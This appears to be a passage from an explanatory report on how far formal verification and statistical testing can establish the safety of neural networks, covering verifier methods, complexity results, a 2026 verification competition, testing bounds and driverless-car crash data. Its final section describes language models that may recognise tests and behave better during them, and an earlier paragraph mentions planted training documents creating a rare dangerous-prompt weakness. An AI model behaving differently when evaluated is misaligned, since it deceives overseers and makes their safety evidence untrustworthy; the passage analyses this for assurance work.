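Bollig then gives a second network with the same layout but less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to approximate the same function. If both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the three units have only three possible on/off patterns, and the network applies one linear formula in each. In two of the patterns, the output is always within 0.07 of the larger input. In the third, which occurs when the first input is more than about 11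 times the second, the error can reach 0.85. For example, the network returns 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0. Three short calculations, one for each pattern, therefore cover infinitely many inputs and find an error that a handful of tests could easily miss.

The method works here because there are few patterns and "the larger of two numbers" is a complete specification. A pedestrian detector has many patterns, and there is no complete specification of what it should detect.

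Engineers therefore verify partial properties that they can write down. The most common is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's classification of it. For an image x₀ and a tolerance ε, the network must give the same class to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

### Bounds and branches

A network with two units is enough to show how a verifier works:

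y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value each unit could have and passes these on to the next layer. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x and cannot both output 1.

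The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0, and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so together they prove the claim, and 1 is also the exact maximum.

A better way of calculating bounds can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels out, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 1. Linear bound propagation does this through all the layers of a network, recording how each unit's limits depend on the input. A related method uses zonotopes, geometric shapes that also represent this dependence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls them a good compromise between speed and precision.

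In all these methods, the calculated bounds must contain every output the network can produce. If everything within the bounds satisfies the property, then so does the network, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The converse does not hold, because the bounds may include an output that violates the property but that no input produces.

A ReLU unit is stable if its input always has the same sign, and a straight line then matches it exactly. For an unstable unit, the line leaves a gap. In the example, the line gives 0.5 at x = 0, while the unit gives 0. In a deep network, each layer's gaps widen the ranges computed for the next layer's inputs, which usually makes more units unstable.

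Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Each case narrows the possible inputs and tightens the bounds on other units. The verifier drops a case once the bounds prove the property there, and splits the remaining cases again.

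If few cases can be dropped early, the work grows exponentially with the number of unstable units. Forty such units could require 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion, which would take 35 years at a millisecond each. Another method splits the input ranges, and it works well for networks with few inputs. With five inputs, cutting each range into 16 parts gives about a million boxes. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

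A verifier checks whether a network has a given property and can answer true, false or unknown. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), it is sound if the property holds whenever it answers true, and complete if it answers true whenever the property holds. A safety argument needs a sound verifier but not necessarily a complete one, because incompleteness only leaves some properties undecided. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Others are complete only if given enough time, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) says of PyRAT on ReLU networks.

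### What the hardness theorems establish

Better software will probably not remove the exponential growth in every case. In 2017, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete if linear constraints define both the allowed inputs and the bad outputs. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem efficiently.

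Verifying ReLU networks is hard because they can compute logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "and". Similarly, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "or", and 1 − a computes "not". A network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, and a verifier that always quickly decided whether some input makes the output 1 would also quickly decide whether any given formula can be made true.

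Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem stays NP-complete even when no hidden layer has more than four ReLU units. They also studied networks whose output becomes their next input, as in a simplified model of a controller that repeatedly steers a vehicle. The task there is to decide whether the system can ever reach a bad state from a given set of starting states.

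The difficulty depends on whether the number of steps is limited and how the limit is written. In unary, a limit of a million steps takes a million symbols, so the problem description is as long as the run. In binary it takes 20 digits, so a short description can specify a very long run. The problem is NP-complete with a unary limit and NEXPTIME-complete with a binary one. Researchers have proved that NEXPTIME-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, but they only suspect this of NP-complete problems. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every such network.

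The proof of undecidability relies on storing a computer's unlimited memory in the digits of a single number. A real controller stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many states. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, though checking every state could take far too long.

The closest theorems for language models concern transformer encoders, which read a whole text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter might. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether an algorithm can decide if a given encoder accepts at least one text. Many practical checks have this form. For example, to verify that a filter never accepts a message with a certain flaw, one must show that no message both has the flaw and is accepted.

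They proved this undecidable for a class of encoders that can read texts of any length and put all their attention on the highest-scoring positions. These encoders can also use a fairly rich representation of each token's position, and small ReLU networks to help calculate the attention scores. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits in the calculations grows only logarithmically with the text's length. It becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits. Deployed models meet both conditions, but the problem can still be extremely hard.

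| Problem | Conditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample for a ReLU network (Katz and colleagues) | Linear constraints on inputs and outputs | NP-complete |
| The same with at most four units per layer (Bournez and colleagues) | Convex sets of inputs and bad outputs | NP-complete |
| Bad state of a repeated four-unit-wide network (Bournez and colleagues) | Limit on steps in unary | NP-complete |
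| | Limit on steps in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| | No limit | Undecidable |
| Text that a transformer encoder accepts (Sälzer and colleagues) | Class described above, any length | Undecidable |
| | Classes that include it, maximum length in unary | NP-complete |
| | Classes that include it, maximum length in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| | Fixed-width arithmetic, any position encoding, any length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

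An assessor who can run a model but not inspect its weights faces a different limit. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a black-box check takes about as many queries as there are possible inputs in the worst case. A model might behave well on every prompt except one, and an assessor who has not tried that prompt cannot tell it from a model that always behaves well. For 100-token prompts, certainty would take about 10⁵⁰⁰ queries. A company that lets outsiders query its model but keeps the weights secret therefore prevents them from proving that the model behaves well on every input, although they can still estimate how often it fails.

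All these results describe the worst case. They show that no method works quickly, or at all, on every network in a class. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify, and the only way to find out is to try. Even networks built to encode logical puzzles can be easy. One set of test problems for verifiers contains 100 such networks, with up to 100 logical variables each, and four verifiers recently solved all of them with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. The theorems also do not rule out incomplete verifiers, which are sound but sometimes answer "unknown", as Sälzer and colleagues acknowledge.

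### Results of the 2026 competition

Researchers compete every year to prove properties of neural networks in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. Most teams chose a cloud computer with 32 virtual processors and one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is modest by the standards of AI research.

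The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The 94% rate makes verification look easier than it is, because nearly a third of the instances concerned tiny sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances and 91% of the rest. A deliberately simple entry that calculated bounds without branching produced only 544 proofs, so branching matters in practice.

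The next table gives the winner's results for eight of the groups.

| Group | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
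| Medium image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameter count predicts difficulty poorly here. The winner solved every instance for the largest network but only 62% of those for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the transformer group excludes images that a basic method could already verify, while some properties for the largest network allowed changes to only a single pixel. Still, it suggests that architecture and how freely the inputs can vary matter as much as size. The lattice networks were easy partly because they have only two inputs.

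Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer instances. This would be a large advance, but a perfect score on these instances is not enough to confirm it. The people who assembled them had also removed the images for which they found counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score.

The largest language models are still far beyond what verifiers can handle. Mistral AI (October 2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which is some 7,600 times as many as the largest network in the competition. The transformers in the competition are closer to it in design, but it is about 14 million times the size of the larger one. Those transformers had only two or three layers, and their makers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. A faster computer would shorten each calculation,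 but the bounds would still loosen at every layer.

### What a proof of local robustness covers

Most of the image properties in the competition are forms of local robustness. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, so each of the 3,072 colour values could stay the same or move one step up or down. A proof for one such image covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, digital images, far too many to test individually. But these images all look the same to a person, and they make up only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images.

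If the pedestrian in the original image turns her head or steps into shadow, many pixels change by more than one step and the proof no longer applies. Some groups in the competition try to represent more realistic changes. One used a network to generate sheared versions of handwritten digits, then checked the classifier on everything this generator could produce within a set range. The winner solved all 72 instances. Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include the distortions a real camera would cause.

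Proving local robustness for each test image also doesn't guarantee it for the next image. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Robustness is certain for each image counted, but the share expected among new images is a statistical estimate that depends on the operational profile, like any other failure rate. A car's software could try to verify every image as it arrived, but this would take too long and would show only that the classification was stable, which it can be even when it is wrong.

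### Networks built to be verifiable

Verification is most convincing when the inputs are few and have a clear physical meaning. The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can therefore write requirements directly in terms of the inputs, such as that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this requirement covers a whole range of distances, angles and speeds, and does not depend on test data.

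When Katz and his colleagues first verified these networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, each of the 186 checks had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools completed all of them. The 47 counterexamples are also useful, because each is a specific encounter that engineers can investigate. However, each proof covers only a single piece of advice. To show that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also have to model how the aircraft move and apply the network repeatedly. Bournez and colleagues studied this harder problem.

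Some teams have started on such problems. In one group of instances, the task was, in effect, to determine whether a controller would make a small drone settle down from any starting point in a given region. The winner solved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs. But the controller network had only 275 parameters, and a second small network approximated the physics of flight, so the proofs depend on how well that second network imitates a real drone.

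Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small neighbourhood around each image and penalises the worst result within those bounds. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight. The competition included image classifiers trained this way. Before the competition, their developer had tried to verify each one on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

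| Data set and tolerance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

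Networks with these guarantees are much less accurate. At the larger tolerance on CIFAR-10, they classified about 57% of images correctly, while the ordinary network in Zhang's random-label experiment classified about 86% correctly when trained on real labels. A car with the more robust network might be harder to fool with altered pixels but miss more pedestrians in ordinary driving.

The first two rows also show that a larger network can be harder to prove robust. The wide network was more accurate, but its certified accuracy was lower and the verifier ran out of time twice as often. If every undecided image turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but a developer who needs a proof has a reason to choose the standard one.

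### Can anyone verify a language model?

For language models, the lack of a specification is at least as serious an obstacle to proof as the number of parameters. No one has expressed "does not help anyone make a weapon" as a mathematical condition on sequences of tokens. Making a slight change to each input is also less natural for text than for images, because a word such as "not" can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

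The sentence classifiers in the competition are an attempt to get around this. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers produced many rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. They then tried to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662.

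A counterexample may not matter much, since many points in the box correspond to no real sentence. A proof is also limited, because a rewording the researchers did not think of may fall outside the box. The proof covers only a network with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the numbers. The proof may still be useful if the small network serves as a filter.

Other researchers replace the transformer with a program that is easier to verify. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, use a small programming language called C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Such a program can check, for instance, that every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing one. Theorists have shown that C-RASP captures much of what transformers can learn to do on texts longer than those they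 trained on. The researchers translate the programs into a form that existing verification tools accept. Learning and verifying each test program took a total of at most 300 seconds.

Unlike enumeration, these proofs can cover texts of any length. But they apply to the C-RASP program, which the researchers learn from examples instead of extracting from a trained transformer. They note that existing translations work only for idealised transformers. To transfer a proof to a deployed model, a developer would have to show that the model and the program always give the same output, which is another verification problem.

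Agarwal and colleagues try to extract the simpler model from the transformer itself. They approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each token. Engineers have good methods for checking automata. But the extraction, as written, needs the transformer's output for every pair of short texts up to a chosen length. Even with a maximum of two tokens per text, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10²⁰ pairs, which is again too many to run.

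### The difference between the proof and the running network

A proof about a network's weights may not hold for the computer that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has too few digits to store 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* explains that results can therefore depend on the order of operations and the precision of the numbers. Two graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so they may classify an image differently if its scores are almost tied.

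When the competition's organisers checked counterexamples, some were so close to the boundary that rounding decided whether they were valid. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance, but then one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, they ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that failed by less than 0.0001 still earned points but no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because a different computer could still give a different result in borderline cases.

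Developers can reduce the problem by proving a stronger property, such as that the right class wins by a margin larger than any possible rounding error. They can also use a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT's makers claim that it does this when run on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for the faster graphics processor. In either case, the developer should run the deployed network with the same precision and software that the proof assumed.

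The verifier may also have faults. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Users can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to take an answer of "proved" on trust. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to write out their proofs, so a separate program can check each step. An assessor would then have to trust only that checker, which could be much smaller and simpler than the verifier.

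## How much can testing and operating experience show?

Verifiers cannot handle the largest networks, but anyone who can run a network can count how often it fails. The statistics are the same for small and large models. Enough correctly scored tests can support a claim of one failure in ten thousand, and sometimes one in a million. Claims of much lower failure rates usually need more tests than anyone can run or score.

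### What a run of successful tests shows

Suppose a developer tests a model on n inputs drawn independently from its operational profile, and that these are held-out tests, so the inputs played no part in building or choosing the model. If the model's pfd is p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants to exclude any value of p for which such a clean run would have had a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

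n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After n tests without a failure, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below about 3/n. The audit of training documents used the same calculation.

If the model fails once in n tests, the limit on the pfd is 4.74/n. If the pfd is p, the expected number of failures is np and the probability of at most one is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. With two failures, the limit is 6.30/n.

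| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| pfd below 10⁻⁶ | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |
| pfd below 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 billion | about 4.7 billion | about 6.3 billion |

At 99% confidence, the numbers are about 50% larger. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives 4.61 million failure-free tests for a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

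The formula does not include model size, so 29,956 tests without a failure support the same claim for a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters as for a language model with a trillion. This is the main advantage of held-out tests over most generalisation bounds.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular model meets the claim. That probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

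### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion

Aircraft engineers faced the problem in the bottom row of the table long before machine learning became common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

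The requirement is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Engineers have hoped to shorten testing by extrapolating. A program fails less often as programmers find and fix its faults, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth, and each repair cut the failure probability about fourfold on average. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd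 fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The corresponding times for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In the testing of one command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

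Testing is more promising for systems that act rarely but can run each test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time to the first failure for the same requirement, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
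| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They set this case aside because flight controls need about ten inputs a second or more, but it fits some uses of machine learning much better. A model that reads one hospital scan an hour needs to give only ten correct answers in ten hours, and a thousand computers could finish the 31.7 years of testing in about 12 days. The testing would require ten billion scans, each with a correct diagnosis to compare against.

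The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observes that faster computers now let engineers simulate very extensive testing, so more of the doubt concerns the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer is right. An oracle can slow testing greatly even when engineers have a formal specification. In Ashmore's test system, the software under test could process about a million cases a second on each processor core, but the rate fell to 320 with the oracle running.

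A pedestrian detector has no formal specification, so a person has to decide the correct output for each test image. One hundred processors, each handling 1,000 images a second, can run the detector on 3 billion images in about eight hours. Labelling those images at ten seconds each would take more than 4,000 person-years.

### Why redundant versions do not remove the problem

Another idea is to build a very reliable system out of moderately reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², per input. At one input a second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ an hour for a system built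 from three programs that testers could realistically assess.

This result depends on the programs failing independently. If they don't, the same three programs could have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1% an hour. When Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers can confirm independence by testing only in systems that fail fairly often. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

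Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect joint failures even from teams that never communicate: some inputs are harder than others. The made-up pedestrian detector from the dry city, which fails on 0.38% of images overall but on 20% of those taken in rain at night, illustrates this. If a second detector had the same error rates and failed independently within each kind of weather, one might expect both to miss the same pedestrian with a probability of 0.38% squared, or 0.0014%. The correct figure, which weights each kind of weather by its share of the images, is

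0.9 × 0.001² + 0.09 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.041%

which is 28 times higher, almost entirely because of rainy nights. Two networks trained on the same photographs probably share more weaknesses than this. A second detector is still worth having, since it cuts missed pedestrians by a factor of about nine here. But the developer has to measure the joint failures directly, which takes as many tests as for any other system with that failure rate.

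### Is there a fixed limit to what tests can support?

Littlewood and Strigini show that a clean record proves little by itself. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

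Littlewood and Strigini had shown how much failure-free operation a given claim needs at a given confidence, so that readers could judge whether they could obtain that much. Other writers have cited this work as showing that nobody can support a claim better than a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any such figure and called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. The limit for a small protection system with a few lines of code is very different from that for air traffic control. They worried more that requirements were rising faster than the means of checking them. The protection system for a planned British reactor needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the requirement at Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

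For a learned model, the limit on testing depends mainly on how many realistic inputs and trustworthy scores are available. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each output of a medical summariser, 29,956 tests take about 2,500 hours, which a company can afford. Three million would take about 125 person-years. Where a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic or chess, a million tests are easy to run.

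### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best public example of this reasoning, because their failures are easy to define and human driving records provide a comparison. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the failure-free formula to the American traffic death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Google's test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

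Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, has since come close to the first of those distances while carrying paying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
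|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, the figures imply about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. Three observed crashes are compatible with a true expected number between about 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so chance cannot explain the difference.

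Even a record with no deaths over this distance would barely support a claim that the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers, who would cause about three at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To support that claim, the fleet would need about 435 million miles with one death, or about 580 million with two. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives a more recent national rate of 1.19 for 2024, which shortens these distances only slightly. The national rate is also a poor match because it includes motorways and counts deaths per mile, while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes and does not report them separately. It relies partly on a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver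 who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulation's accuracy.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, although it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has independently examined an earlier period. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company published its driverless mileage.

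The result also depends on which drivers and cars are used for comparison. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many older cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, not yet peer-reviewed, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. But according to a report described by the newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. A single incident makes up a third of the evidence for that figure, so it seems to rest on about three crashes. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

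The mileage is strong evidence that Waymo's service, with its sensors, remote assistance and choice of routes, has injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on the same streets. It is much weaker evidence about any single neural network inside the cars. Waymo also accumulated these miles after release, so they could not have supported the original decision to remove the driver.

### When the tests differ from real use

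The 3/n rule assumes that the tests follow the operational profile, which developers seldom know before release. A company can record the roads its cars will use, but nobody knows what people will ask a new chatbot, and their requests change as they discover what it can do.

A developer can sometimes allow for the error. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in the tests, the pfd in use is at most w times the pfd under the test profile. Rain at night is ten times as common in the wet city as in the dry one, and no other condition increases by as large a factor, so w is 10. The detector's pfd is 0.38% in the dry city, so it is at most 3.8% in the wet one. The true figure is 2.36%. If tests in the dry city had established a limit of one failure in a million, the limit for the wet city would be one in 100,000.

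This works only if the developer can put a number on w. Distribution shift often produces inputs that never appeared in the tests, such as a new kind of electric scooter, and w is infinite for those inputs. Even within a known condition such as rain, heavier rain might make the images harder. The developer then needs new tests under the new conditions, or a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and hands control to something else.

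The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but they may show only a few dozen pedestrians, hundreds of times each. Those frames cannot support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

The mismatch between tests and use is worst for deliberate attacks. No number of random tests can establish that a model resists them, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If a model gives dangerous instructions for one prompt in a billion, ordinary users may never see it happen, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it every time and publish it for others. The planted documents in Souly's experiments created a weakness of this kind.

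A developer can instead treat each attempt by a hired attacker as a test and count how many succeed. The result applies to those attackers and the time they had. It is hard to extend to other attackers because they learn from each other, and one success can lead to thousands more.

### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If a developer tests a model 20,000 times, finds a failure, retrains the model and then runs 10,000 tests without a failure, only those last 10,000 apply to the model that ships. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm it could do. Engineers who change one module of ordinary code can at least argue that the other modules are unchanged, but further training can change every parameter in a model.

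Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. The company defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, where analysts often group several manufacturers' braking systems together. It also assesses each new release separately before using it. The totals therefore show that the company's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, but there is less evidence for any single version. If a fleet drove 5 million miles a week and changed its software every four weeks, each version would drive 20 million miles. If a version had no serious crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its serious crash rate would be 0.15 per million miles, only a little below the human benchmark of 0.21.

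Part of the old count can sometimes carry over. If the new model is wrong on an input, then either the old model was wrong too or the two models disagree. Therefore

pfd of new model ≤ pfd of old model + probability that they disagree

Checking whether two classifiers disagree requires no labels, so the developer can compare them on millions of recorded images. If they agree on 3 million randomly chosen images, the second term is below one in a million with 95% confidence. This could justify compressing a tested model or moving it to a different processor. It helps little after a major update, which is supposed to change many answers, or with a chatbot that can phrase the same correct answer in many ways.

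### When the scoring is wrong

The 3/n rule also assumes that the developer recognises every failure. If the scoring misses half of them at random, the limit doubles to 6/n, which is tolerable. But if it always misses the same kind, as with the overlooked wheelchair users, no number of clean tests can establish a limit on how often that kind occurs.

The opposite mistake is to count correct answers as failures. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 programming tasks, gives a model a real fault report and runs tests on the model's repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so an honest and perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%.

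The audit also found that the training data for leading models had included some of the problems, so these were no longer held-out tests for those models. A model might pass a faulty test by reproducing the expected repair from its training data. Faulty tests and prior exposure bias the score in opposite directions, and nobody can correct for them without knowing the size of each effect. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

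Such errors matter more as the claim gets stricter. A benchmark with 16% faulty tasks can still show that one model is much better than another. But a developer needs 3 million tests to support a claim of one failure in a million. If an automatic scorer wrongly reports a failure in one test out of a thousand, people have to recheck about 3,000 reported failures. Rechecking that many is feasible, provided the scorer does not also miss real failures.

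### Models that recognise tests

Ordinary software behaves differently under test only if somebody programs it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel engine software that detected emissions checks. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use because its training text contains many descriptions of tests. If it then behaves better during tests, the failure count will be too low even if the test prompts closely match what users ask.

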